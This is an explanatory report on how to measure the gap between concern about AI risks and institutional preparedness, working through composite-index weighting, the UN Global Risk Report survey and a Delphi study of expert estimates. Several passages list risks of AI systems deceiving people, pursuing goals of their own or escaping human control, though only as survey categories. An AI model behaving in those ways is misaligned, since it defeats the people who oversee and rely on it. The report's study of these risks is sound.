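# Measuring the gap between concern about AI risks and institutional preparedness for them

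## What is being compared, and how each side can be measured

A preparedness gap is the shortfall between how serious a risk is and how ready institutions are to deal with it. Governments, international bodies and researchers have begun to look for such gaps in artificial intelligence (AI), where the risks range from AI-assisted cyberattacks to the loss of human control over AI systems. They measure public concern with surveys, and institutional readiness by scoring countries, simulating crises, checking governments against lists of capabilities they should have, and adding up funding. Comparing the two kinds of results takes more care than it seems to.

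In a hypothetical country A, citizens and security experts are surveyed about an AI-enabled cyberattack on hospitals, and both groups rate it as grave. The government has named a lead ministry and promised a rapid response in its national cyber strategy, but nobody has ever rehearsed that response. The ministry's duty officer does not know who can order a hospital network to be taken offline, and hospital staff do not know whom to call at night.

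The survey measures perceived importance, meaning how serious respondents judge a risk to be. Surveyors often compute it by multiplying rated likelihood by rated severity. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same two dimensions in its proposal for measuring how well a country could withstand harm from advanced AI. If A's citizens rate the attack 4 out of 5 for likelihood and 5 out of 5 for severity, its importance is 20 out of 25. However, a near-certain nuisance (5 times 1) and a very unlikely catastrophe (1 times 5) both score 5, though they call for quite different preparations.

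Preparedness is the ability of institutions to foresee, prevent, respond to and recover from a harm, before events have tested it. The United Nations disaster-risk office (UNDRR), in *Preparedness* (2017), defines it as the "knowledge and capacities" that governments, organisations and individuals develop for this purpose. It uses "readiness" for the ability to respond quickly and appropriately when needed. Country A has some preparedness and, as far as anyone can tell, little readiness.

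### Capacity, capability and performance

*A Public Health Preparedness Logic Model* (Stoto, Nelson and colleagues, 2017) separates capacities, such as infrastructure, trained staff and procedures, from capabilities, meaning the ability to use them in an emergency. In its example, a country's strong laboratories and skilled microbiologists may achieve little if nobody can mobilise them in time, or if the results never reach decision-makers.

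Country A's strategy and its ministry's legal powers, staff and money are capacity. The ability to take an infected hospital network offline within an hour, even at three in the morning, would be a capability. Performance is what the ministry and the hospitals do during a real attack.

Stoto and colleagues prefer to measure capabilities because countries achieve the same capability in different ways. One country might detect an outbreak through a national system of electronic medical records, another through older methods of disease reporting. Assessors who only inventoried record systems would unfairly rate the second country lower. However, outsiders can count laws and laboratories remotely, but they can observe a capability only when a country uses it.

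Performance in a real emergency would show how prepared institutions are, but serious emergencies are infrequent and each is different. Afterwards, organisations can hold an after-action review to reconstruct what people did and why. *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* recommends describing such incidents in terms of capacities and capabilities, so that lessons from one type of event can be applied to another. Between emergencies, anyone measuring preparedness has to infer what institutions could do from what they have, and then infer what they would actually do.

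### The instruments

Opinion and expert surveys record answers, from which an analyst infers what people believe. If the respondents are experts, the analyst may be able to take a further step and infer something about the risk itself. Surveys can also ask about preparedness. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reports that the UK published the first round of an annual public survey on risk perception, resilience and preparedness in July 2025. However, people can rate a government's plans without having seen them, in which case the survey measures the institution's reputation.

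A composite index combines many indicators into one score by scaling, weighting and adding them. One example is the *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. It covers 194 countries and found that 132 had a national cybersecurity strategy and 139 had an active computer incident response team. These are observations of capacity, from which readers infer capability. Country A would earn its mark for having a strategy, but the head of the agency's development bureau concedes in the foreword that "Simply committing to action is not enough". Some indicators are even less direct. Gandhi and colleagues suggest the number of users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a stand-in for a country's supply of cybersecurity professionals.

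Exercises come closer to measuring capability, since observers watch people make decisions. In a tabletop exercise, officials or experts talk through an invented crisis. Drills are more hands-on. The ITU has run more than 58, involving over 160 countries, in which participants investigate simulated attacks and work out how to contain them. An exercise would quickly expose country A's missing phone number. Evaluators still have to infer how people would handle a real crisis, which gives no notice, may last for months, and need not resemble the organisers' scenario.

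In a capability assessment, assessors judge whether a government could perform each function on a list. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes each capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. The UK runs an internal assessment of 23 response capabilities against worst-case scenarios, and the Cabinet Office reports that in 2026 the UK set up a team to challenge the results for the first time. How closely assessors' judgements match real ability depends on who the assessors are, what they have seen and which government they have in mind. Mengesha and colleagues assume a generically competent government, so their ratings indicate what a state would need to build in advance but leave open what any particular state already has.

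Budget tracking measures spending, or often only announced spending. The UK government promised £210 million in its 2026 cyber plan for the public sector, the *Government Cyber Action Plan*, as the trade site Cyber Exchange reported in *Government sets out refreshed plans to strengthen public sector cyber security*. At the start of the plan, the government accepts that it will miss its earlier target of making all its organisations resilient to known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030. The plan also repeats an official finding that cyber risk to government is "critically high". It therefore contains a judgement of importance, a sum of money and an admission about capability, and nobody could work out any one of them from the other two.

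### Building a composite index

The composite index involves more hidden decisions than the other instruments. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), produced by the OECD and the European Commission's research centre. The most important of its ten steps are choosing indicators, putting them on a common scale, giving each a weight, and adding them up.

Suppose an index of cyber preparedness scores country A and its neighbour, B, on three indicators. A common way to scale an indicator is to subtract the lowest possible value from the raw score, divide by the range and multiply by 100. The scaled scores are in brackets.

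| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended laws and policies in force (scale 0 to 20) | 18 (90) | 10 (50) |
| Response staff per million people (scale 0 to 50) | 30 (60) | 20 (40) |
| National rehearsals in five years (scale 0 to 5) | 0 (0) | 4 (80) |
| Index with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 63 | 53 |
| Index with weights of 20%, 30% and 50% | 36 | 62 |

Under the first set of weights, A scores 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 0 = 63 and leads by ten points. Under the second, which gives rehearsals half the total, B leads by 26, although neither country has changed. If laws and staff share the remaining weight, B leads once rehearsals count for more than about 27 percent of the total.

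Equal weights also express a view about what matters. The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements". In its example, an index of technological achievement, South Korea ranks fifth of 23 countries with equal weights and second with weights drawn from experts' pairwise comparisons of the indicators.

Changing a scale can also reverse the ranking, and the change is harder to notice. With equal weights, B beats A by 57 to 50. If the designers set the top of the rehearsal scale at ten rather than five, B's four rehearsals fall from 80 points to 40 and its index drops to 43. A is then ahead, even though the weights are the same.

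Adding scores lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. The OECD gives the example of two countries that score 21, 1, 1, 1 and 6, 6, 6, 6 on four indicators. Both average 6, but their geometric means, found by multiplying the four scores and taking the fourth root, are 2.14 and 6. Country A's rehearsal score is zero, so a geometric mean would give it an index of zero. That seems too harsh on a ministry with real staff and powers, but an index of 63 is surely too generous to one that has never practised. The right rule depends on whether good laws can substitute for practice during a cyberattack, which statistical methods cannot establish.

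### Why the gap is not a subtraction

Putting the importance rating and the preparedness index on a scale of 100 gives them the same endpoints but no common unit, so subtracting one from the other does not measure a gap. A's importance rating of 20 out of 25 becomes 80 out of 100, which means that respondents chose answers near the top of the questionnaire's scale. The preparedness index of 63 is a weighted mixture of statutes, staff and rehearsals, and there is no standard for how much preparedness an importance of 80 requires. Subtracting the two gives 17, or 44 with the second set of weights.

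When Gandhi and colleagues tried out their indicators on Australia, they could not say whether the results amounted to adequate resilience, because they had no defined ideal state and no comparable scores for other countries. Many of their data sources were rankings, and a country can rank above its neighbours even when all of them are unprepared.

Even if we accept both scales, how we combine them can change which risk looks more neglected. Suppose a grave risk scores 90 for importance and 70 for preparedness, and a lesser one scores 25 and zero. Subtracting preparedness from importance gives gaps of 20 and 25, so the lesser risk looks more neglected. Multiplying importance by the missing preparedness (100 minus the score) gives 2,700 and 2,500, so the grave risk does. Comparing ranks avoids this arithmetic. A risk that ranks second of ten in importance and ninth in preparedness has plainly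 had less attention than most of the others. But ranks don't show how large the differences are, and in a country unprepared for all ten risks, one would still rank first for preparedness.

The comparison is also harder when different people rate importance and preparedness. Citizens may rate importance while officials answer the questionnaire used to score preparedness, and officials have reasons to be generous. Asking the same people both questions removes that mismatch, but their importance ratings may still partly reflect how prepared they think institutions are. The OECD handbook warns that experts asked to distribute points by importance may instead distribute them by urgency, for example by giving more to ozone emissions because they feel too little has been done about them. Subtracting a preparedness score from such a rating counts the same shortfall twice.

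The two sides often concern different institutions. A's citizens probably have their own government and hospitals in mind. A country index mostly covers national laws and agencies, while the United Nations survey of global risks, as Gandhi and colleagues describe it, assesses the preparedness of multilateral institutions. Even within one country, it can be hard to decide whose performance to measure. *The European experience with testing and surveillance during the first phase of the COVID-19 pandemic* describes this difficulty in European public health, which involves national, regional and local agencies, hospitals, family doctors and bodies outside the health sector. A cyberattack on hospitals would also involve software suppliers and telecoms companies.

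### Predictive validity and the search for weaknesses

A fairly direct way to test a preparedness score is to check its predictive validity, the degree to which a score given beforehand agrees with results observed later. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, give the example that if a measure of how well hospital staff follow infection-control rules is valid, hospitals that score high on it should have fewer deaths among surgical patients. To test a cyber index, researchers would record the scores, wait for an attack that hits many of the scored countries, and check whether those with high scores restored their services sooner. Such a test requires a shock that reaches many countries at once. COVID-19 was one for health scores such as the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which rates the capacity of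 195 countries to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks.

Stoto and colleagues object that such instruments were never meant to predict. The Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary review of a country's health defences that the World Health Organization helps to run, exists to find gaps and direct donors' money towards them. For that use, the missing items must be necessary for a good response, even if having them all would not guarantee one. Country A's ministry can see from the zero for rehearsals what to do next, whether or not A's total predicts anything. Conversely, national income might forecast recovery times rather well without showing the ministry what to repair.

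This defence supports the single items much better than it supports the total. Finding out that a ministry has never practised doesn't require a weighted sum or a league table. Calling an item necessary also implies that countries without it fare worse when an attack comes, and that claim needs its own evidence. Stoto and colleagues would look for that evidence in detailed studies of how particular responses unfolded, because the effect of any one factor in a system this complex may depend on leadership, organisational history and much else that a correlation across countries leaves out.

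## The United Nations survey that rated both importance and preparedness

The UN Global Risk Report is a survey in which people from government, business, civil society, academia and the UN system rate 28 global risks for both importance and preparedness. For the second edition, published on 15 September 2026, the United Nations surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries. The survey ran from 19 February to 24 April, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026). The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) drew on about the same number of experts.

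Respondents judged multilateral institutions to be least prepared for technological risks. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that AI and frontier technologies ranked 24th of 28 for preparedness, cybersecurity breakdown 26th and geoengineering disasters 27th. The concentration of power through technology, for instance in private companies, ranked 22nd. Concern about AI and power concentration had risen sharply since the first survey in 2024. AI-related risks entered the top ten in Europe and North America, according to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), though inaction on climate change remained the most important risk overall.

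In 2024 AI tied with geoengineering and power concentration for places 21 to 23 in preparedness, so it has slipped only one to three places. In the first survey, a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale separated those three risks from the next ones down, and the two surveys may have reached rather different people.

### How the first survey produced its scores

The United Nations (2024) ran the first survey online from February to May 2024 and published the results in 2025. It kept 1,111 of 1,786 responses. It removed 144 people who did not consent, 511 who completed less than 53 percent of the questions, six duplicate replies from member states and 14 people it could not place in a group. Nearly a third of those who consented gave up early, and those who continued were presumably more interested in global risks.

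The largest groups of respondents were risk experts and academics (436) and people from civil society organisations (387). Another 106 came from the private sector, 86 worked for the UN and 83 answered officially for member states. The UN drew its civil society respondents from organisations it accredits and its business respondents from its corporate network, the Global Compact. Most of the sample therefore had closer ties to the UN than the general public has, so respondents may have been better informed about its institutions or more attached to them.

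Every respondent rated all 28 risks from 1 to 7 on how likely they were to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050, and again on how severe the impact would be. Importance is the product of the two ratings, so it can range from 1 to 49, and choosing the midpoint of both scales gives 16. The actual scores ranged from 23.4 for a space-based event, such as a solar storm or an asteroid impact, to 37.2 for inaction on climate change.

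Respondents also rated, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very able"), how able multilateral institutions were to identify a risk before it became a serious threat, to reduce its likelihood, and to mitigate the harm and ensure timely recovery. The preparedness score is the average of these three ratings. The questions cover most of what preparedness ordinarily means, but they concern ability in general, and each respondent had to decide what evidence counted.

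Asking for three ratings of each of the 28 risks would have added 84 questions, so the survey gave each respondent five risks at random. With 1,111 respondents, that averages about 198 people per risk (1,111 × 5 ÷ 28). The true numbers were probably lower, because the preparedness questions came last and the UN kept responses from some people who had stopped before the end. Random assignment prevented respondents from choosing the risks they felt strongly about, but it also meant that they might rate risks outside their expertise, such as a refugee policy specialist rating the world's defences against solar storms.

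### What respondents thought about AI

AI and frontier technologies scored 31.0 for importance, which put them 17th of 28 and slightly below the average of 31.5. They scored 4.1 for preparedness, against an average of 4.3.

| | Identification | Reduction | Mitigation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and frontier technologies | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Average of all 28 risks | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.3 |

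Nearly all of AI's shortfall lies in identification, where only space-based events, cybersecurity breakdown and geoengineering disasters scored lower. AI's mitigation score was level with the average, so respondents apparently believed that multilateral institutions would cope with harm from AI about as well as with most other harms, once they had noticed it. The ratings therefore suggest that the institutions need better monitoring and early warning more than better emergency plans, a distinction that the 4.1 alone does not show.

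It is hard to tell which AI risks respondents had in mind. The United Nations defined the risk as adverse effects of progress in AI "and related technological capabilities" on societies and ecosystems, and gave inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples. The examples did not include loss of human control over AI systems. Inequality and misinformation were also separate items in the survey, as were cybersecurity breakdown and power concentration. A respondent worried about AI-assisted attacks on hospitals could have expressed that concern under AI, cybersecurity or both. A single rating for such a broad category can't show which institutions would need to act or what they would need to do.

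### From two scores to eleven "Global Vulnerabilities"

The first report combined the two sets of scores into a list of eleven "Global Vulnerabilities", which it presented as both very important and poorly prepared for. Misinformation and disinformation stood alone at the top. The rest formed three clusters:

- technological: cybersecurity breakdown, AI and frontier technologies, and power concentration
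- societal: a new pandemic, biological risks, and the mass movement of people
- environmental: natural resource shortages, biodiversity decline, natural hazards, and large-scale pollution

The United Nations plotted importance against preparedness on a chart and shaded the area where importance was high and preparedness low. It described the vulnerabilities as "a product of the scores" but published neither a formula nor a cut-off. The online version, *UN Global Risk Report*, ranks each risk by vulnerability and explains only that the ranking combines importance with preparedness. A later chapter of the printed report returns to the list, naming ten risks and leaving out large-scale pollution.

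Since the scores for all 28 risks are public, anyone can try out formulas. Three obvious ones, worked here for AI, are:

1. **Difference in ranks.** AI is 17th in importance. It shares places 21 to 23 in preparedness, so it counts as 22nd. The gap is 22 − 17 = 5 places.
2. **Difference in standardised scores.** This measures how far a risk lies from the average in units of the standard deviation, the typical spread among the 28 risks. AI is 0.5 below average in importance, where the standard deviation is 3.14, giving −0.16. It is 0.19 below average in preparedness, where the standard deviation is only 0.26, giving −0.73. The gap is −0.16 − (−0.73) = 0.57.
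3. **Importance times unpreparedness.** Subtracting preparedness from 8 turns the scale round, so that a 7 becomes a 1. The gap is 31.0 × (8 − 4.1) = 120.9.

The table applies them to nine of the risks, averaging the places of any that tie.

| Risk | Importance | Preparedness | Rank gap | Standardised gap | Product | Among the eleven? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 35.4 | 4.0 | 21.5 | 2.35 | 142 | Yes |
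| Cybersecurity breakdown | 31.7 | 3.9 | 12.5 | 1.55 | 130 | Yes |
| Proliferation of non-state actors | 30.8 | 3.9 | 8 | 1.26 | 126 | No |
| AI and frontier technologies | 31.0 | 4.1 | 5 | 0.57 | 121 | Yes |
| Large-scale war | 32.6 | 4.3 | 5 | 0.32 | 121 | No |
| Power concentration | 30.8 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0.51 | 120 | Yes |
| Large-scale pollution | 36.0 | 4.6 | 2 | 0.27 | 122 | Yes |
| Climate change inaction | 37.2 | 4.8 | 0 | −0.10 | 119 | No |
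| Space-based event | 23.4 | 3.6 | 0 | 0.04 | 103 | No |

Misinformation ranks first and cybersecurity second whichever formula is used. AI is joint eighth by ranks, seventh by standardised scores and tenth by the product, so it is among the eleven under each formula. It is in that group because preparedness for it was rated low. More than half of the 28 risks scored higher for importance, so calling AI one of the most important risks overstated the 2024 results.

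The omission of non-state actors, the survey's term for terrorist groups, criminal organisations and others outside state control, is harder to explain. They rank third, third and fourth under the three formulas. Respondents ranked them one place above power concentration in importance and thought institutions were less prepared for them than for power concentration. Any formula that raises a risk's score for greater importance and lower preparedness must therefore put non-state actors ahead, yet only power concentration made the list. Perhaps the UN preferred groups of related risks to a strict cut-off, since each of its clusters belongs to a single category. That would be a reasonable way to organise a report, but it would make the list partly an editorial choice.

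Large-scale war also reaches the top eleven under every formula. Each formula then has to leave out two of the UN's choices. Ranks exclude pollution and power concentration, standardised scores exclude pollution and biological risks, and the product excludes power concentration and biological risks. Pollution drops out under standardised scores because preparedness varies so little between risks that standardising magnifies small differences in it. The product leaves those differences small and gives importance more influence.

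The two scores also tend to rise together. Across the 28 risks their correlation is 0.47, or 0.29 without the space-based event, which is last on both. (A correlation of 1 would mean they moved in perfect step, and zero that they were unrelated.) Respondents considered climate inaction the most important risk and the one for which institutions were best prepared. These results are in some tension with the preface, in which Secretary-General António Guterres wrote that "we remain dangerously unprepared for the risks that matter most". He may be right that preparedness is too low everywhere, but the survey doesn't define how much would be enough, and its relative preparedness scores were somewhat higher for the risks that respondents considered more important.

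### Rounding and sampling error

The published scores are rounded to one decimal place, which is coarse when so many risks lie close together. AI's 4.1 could be anywhere from 4.05 to 4.15, and its 31.0 from 30.95 to 31.05, so the product could lie between 119.2 and 122.6. With every other score held fixed, AI could rank anywhere from eighth to thirteenth, or from fifth to tenth under the standardised formula.

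Rounding does not justify omitting non-state actors, because their product is at least 124.5, which is above the highest value possible for AI. Rounding also does not explain why the printed overall score for misinformation is 4.0 when its three printed components average 3.8. Misinformation ranks first under all three formulas with either number.

Sampling error is the larger problem, because only about 200 people rated preparedness for each risk. The UN did not publish the spread of their answers. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a plausible figure on a seven-point scale, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 0.2 points either way. AI's shortfall against the average is also 0.2 points. With that margin, the product for AI could be anywhere between about 114 and 127, a range that includes the scores of 15 other risks.

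The ordering in the middle of the list is therefore mostly noise. Misinformation's lead is too large to be explained by that noise, but cybersecurity's second place is less certain. The scores put AI somewhere in the upper or middle part of the list, but they can't establish that its gap is larger than that of, say, large-scale war.

### Whether respondents knew enough to judge

All 28 preparedness scores fall between 3.6 and 4.8, a range that covers a fifth of the scale and sits close to its midpoint. Institutions might be moderately prepared on every item. The averages might also combine high scores from optimists with low scores from pessimists. Or many respondents might have known little about the institutions and chosen something near 4, as people often do when they are unsure. Publishing the distribution of answers, especially how many people picked exactly 4, would help to separate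 these explanations.

The third explanation is plausible for AI in particular. To rate the institutions well, respondents would need to know which multilateral bodies work on AI, what powers and staff they have, and how quickly they could act. Few people know that even about their own government. The survey asked respondents for their fields of expertise, so the UN could compare AI specialists' ratings with everyone else's. If the specialists gave AI a 3 and the others a 4.2, the average would mainly reflect how few specialists had taken part.

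The global ranking also depends on where respondents live. Of the 1,111 respondents, 514 (46 percent) came from Europe and North America, compared with 90 from Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and 71 from North Africa and Western Asia. In 2024, respondents in the last two regions ranked AI among the ten most important risks, but those in Europe and North America did not. The published method includes no weighting by region, so Europe and North America had the most influence on the global importance score. Weighting the regions equally would probably have moved AI up from 17th.

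The survey also rates only multilateral institutions, which are just part of the defence against most AI risks. National governments write and enforce most laws, and companies decide which AI systems to release. A country with an excellent emergency team would get no credit in this survey, and a low score for multilateral institutions might partly reflect a belief that others are responsible. Other surveys cover governments. Ipsos (2026), for example, found that people were growing more worried about global risks and were not sure that governments were ready for them.

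Perceptions can still be useful evidence. The United Nations argues that they influence which risks institutions act on and whether policies win support, so they matter even when they are mistaken. They also make it easier to compare different risks. An inventory of laws and equipment for pandemics has little in common with one for AI, but a respondent can at least try to rate preparedness for both on the same scale. Some respondents, such as UN staff and government delegates, have also watched these institutions try to coordinate, and may have learned things that a count of treaties or agencies would not show.

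The pattern of answers suggests that respondents understood the questions and were not simply guessing, but it is weaker evidence that they could judge the institutions. For natural hazards, they rated institutions higher at mitigating harm (4.4) than at reducing the likelihood of the event (4.0), which makes sense because nobody can prevent an earthquake. For weapons of mass destruction, they rated institutions higher at identification (4.8) than at mitigation (3.8), perhaps because inspectors may find a weapons programme but little can undo a nuclear explosion. People could give these answers from general knowledge of earthquakes and bombs without knowing anything about the UN.

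Another weakness is that, under all three formulas, a fall in perceived importance shrinks the gap even if preparedness stays the same. According to the United Nations, the perceived importance of biological risks and new pandemics fell more between 2024 and 2026 than any other measure. In 2024 a new pandemic scored 32.1 for importance and 4.2 for preparedness, a product of 122. If importance fell to 29 and preparedness did not change, the product would fall to 110, and the world would look better protected only because people were less worried. As allAfrica reported, the second edition cautions that environmental risks that have slipped down the list may only have become less visible, and that issues receiving less attention often lose funding. The same caution should apply in reverse to AI, because part of any growth in its measured gap will come from publicity.

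### The barriers respondents named

The survey also asked what stands in the way of dealing with each risk. Respondents could pick up to two barriers for each of their five risks, and in 2024 they made 9,769 choices in all. The most common were:

| Barrier | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Weak governance or coordination | 1,568 |
| Lack of political consensus | 1,388 |
| Lack of trust and accountability | 1,026 |
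| Incorrect prioritisation of risks | 871 |
| Inadequate data and information | 823 |
| Strong public, political or corporate resistance | 701 |
| Inadequate funding | 640 |

The order of a list like this depends a good deal on how the designers divide up the options. The questionnaire split money between two answers. One drew under 7 percent of mentions, which on its own makes money look like a minor obstacle, and the other, "insufficient finance options", drew another 403 mentions. Together they make 1,043, enough to overtake trust and accountability for third place. Governance and coordination shared a single answer, and two separate ones would have divided its votes.

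These totals also cover all 28 risks. The United Nations reported barriers for individual risks only for the ten most important, which did not include AI. These barriers differed considerably. Lack of political consensus was a particular problem for large-scale war, while the main obstacles for misinformation included gaps in data and poor channels of communication. AI might not resemble either of these risks, so the overall ranking of barriers is weak evidence about what holds back preparation for it.

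In the 2026 survey, respondents again put weak governance, lack of consensus and eroding trust at the top of the list of obstacles, as allAfrica reported. Yet 86 percent also said funding for risk reduction was insufficient. These results are compatible because people who can name only two obstacles may leave money out and still agree, when asked directly, that there isn't enough of it. The second edition singled out natural hazards and the possible collapse of multilateral institutions as particularly underfunded.

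## How experts and the public rate AI risks

The United Nations asked about AI as one broad risk among 28. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) divided it into 24 risks and asked 272 specialists about them. The panel's highest estimate was a 21.5 percent chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, weapons design or hacking, would cause a catastrophe within five years. Business leaders and the American public have answered other questions about AI, and how concerned they appear depends heavily on the question.

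### How the Delphi study worked

A Delphi study is a survey repeated in rounds. Panellists answer anonymously, see what the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. Anonymity is meant to stop them from following the most eminent panellist. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 panellists completed all of them.

The 24 risks came from a catalogue kept at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and ranged from discrimination to AI systems pursuing goals of their own. Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 people rated the lack of transparency in AI systems and 34 rated environmental harm. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). For example, someone might put 50 points on "substantial" (3), 30 on "severe" (4) and 20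 on "catastrophic" (5). That person's probability of a catastrophe by late 2030 is 20%, and their severity score is the weighted average of the levels, 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.7.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
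| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

These five risks have the highest severity scores. Only 0.05 points separate them and their intervals overlap, so their order means little. "Competitive dynamics" is the pressure on companies and states to release unsafe systems in order to win a race.

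The chance of catastrophe is more informative than the mean severity, which treats the five levels as evenly spaced. An expert who is certain of substantial harm (1 to 99 casualties, for physical harm) has a mean severity of 3, and so does an expert who expects a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of more than a million deaths.

Of the 24 risks, 18 had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent or more (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues warn against this sort of reasoning because the risks are probably correlated. Some risks also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under either of the first two rows of the table.

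### Whether the two scenarios measure the preparedness gap

Panellists rated the 18 risks under a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments continue their current efforts but add no further measures against AI risks. They also rated a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which both make sensible and cost-effective efforts. Mean severity was lower for every risk in the second scenario, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five risks stayed above a 10 percent chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities (12 percent); weapons and cyberattacks (12 percent); environmental harm (12 percent); power centralisation (11 percent); and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). None of the 18 risks fell below 5 percent.

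The difference between the scenarios looks like a good measure of the preparedness gap. Both figures are probabilities of the same outcome, so it makes sense to subtract one from the other, unlike an importance rating and a preparedness index. The difference would be the risk that institutions could remove with reasonable effort but haven't. The gap would be about 10 percentage points for competitive dynamics, or nearly three fifths of the original risk, and 7 points for power centralisation, or about two fifths.

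However, the panellists had to imagine the mitigations. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short to avoid steering them, and accept that different experts may have pictured different policies. One might have thought of voluntary testing by companies, another of a licensing law. The study also did not assess which measures would work or how feasible they are. The difference therefore mostly reflects how much faith experts have in unspecified measures.

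A small difference could mean that institutions already do everything useful, or that nobody knows of anything useful to do. A readiness index should give those two situations opposite scores. A large difference may partly reflect a high starting point, since a risk rated at 21 percent has further to fall than one rated at 11 percent.

The second scenario assumes that governments and companies are all making sensible efforts, which in itself reduces some of the risks being rated. One of the 24 risks is "governance failure", defined as regulation and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI. The assumption removes much of that failure, along with some of the pressure to cut corners in a race. That may explain part of the large fall for competitive dynamics.

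The business-as-usual ratings still improve on the importance question in the UN survey, because the business-as-usual question specified how much preparation to assume. Someone rating AI for the UN could assume anything from no preparation to very good preparation.

### Who should act and who would be harmed

Panellists also rated how responsible and how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are. They gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies. Both had median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for most risks. They rated AI users and people affected by AI decisions the most vulnerable, also at 4 or 5, but gave them at most moderate responsibility. Companies that supply computing power or data were rated among the least vulnerable, with a median of 2 for most risks. Among industries, the panel considered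 information, finance and national security the most exposed.

Saeri and colleagues point out that other dangerous technologies divide responsibility and vulnerability in a similar way. Airline passengers cannot inspect an engine, so they depend on engineers and regulators. Compulsory standards, enforcement and liability give those people strong reasons to be careful, but the equivalents for AI are new or missing. This argument about preparedness is the researchers' interpretation of the ratings, because the panel did not assess any regulator or company.

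The panel rated each actor's responsibility for a risk, defined as a combination of its obligation to deal with the risk, its influence over the harm, and its capability, meaning the skills and resources to address it. Panellists gave one rating for all three, so a regulator with a clear duty and hardly any technical staff could score 4, as could a well-staffed one with a weaker duty. Separate ratings would have produced a rough expert judgement of preparedness for each risk.

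Responsibility is also partly a moral question, which more evidence can't settle. One panellist compared AI to a knife and argued that users should bear more blame for discrimination than developers. Another thought cloud companies were highly responsible, because they decide which tools for detecting bias are available and at what price. Most of the people assigning responsibility worked outside the institutions they were judging. Of the 227 who gave an employer, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations, 12 in government and nine at companies building the most advanced AI.

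### How far to trust the probabilities

The researchers describe their probabilities as expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Events that calibrated forecasters rate at 20 percent happen about 20 percent of the time. Nobody has checked whether the panel is calibrated, and for most of these catastrophes there is no record to check against. The intervals in the table show how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, but they do not account for the chance that such experts are wrong as a group.

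The choice of experts may well have raised the figures. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people from their own database and through nominations, and 163 of them (20 percent) took part. The remaining 109 or so participants presumably came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. People worried about AI have more reason to take part in such a survey. If the 163 put a risk at 21.5 percent on average and the 663 who did not take part would have put it at 5 percent, the average for everyone invited would be about 8 percent. The size of the effect is unknown, but it could easily be larger than the differences between the leading risks.

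Reporting the mean adds to the problem. If eight experts say 5 percent and two say 87.5 percent, the mean is 21.5 percent, which none of them believes. The panel did disagree sharply about the chance of catastrophe. Medians are less sensitive to a few extreme answers or to people dropping out. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of AI researchers considers a pessimistic case in which the least concerned people left before the end, and finds that the median estimate for human extinction would still have been 5 percent.

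Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do. They also say their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is loose agreement, since 2 percent and 20 percent are an order of magnitude apart. Forecasting tournaments have produced figures of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, although these are for a catastrophe that kills 800 million people.

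The Delphi definition of catastrophe was much broader. More than a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, a "total surveillance state" and the worldwide collapse of democracy each counted. These thresholds equate one death with $100,000, a rate few people would accept. A panellist thinking about money could therefore report a much higher chance of catastrophe than one thinking about lives, even if both expected the same future. The researchers also suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million.

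The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a trial with six experts, because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. The next level down still ends at $10 billion, so the scale has no level for a loss of $50 billion.

These weaknesses matter because the paper compares its results with standards for tolerable risk, citing guidance on dam safety, and concludes that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would be intolerable. Dam engineers can estimate failure rates partly from the many past dam failures. The Delphi figures are better evidence that specialists consider these risks serious than that any of them exceeds a regulatory limit.

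### The time horizon

The Delphi panel looked five years ahead, while the World Economic Forum, for its 2026 report, asked people to estimate the "likely impact (severity)" of 33 global risks over two and ten years. Adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. Because the same people answered both questions, the 25-place difference reflects only the change in time horizon.

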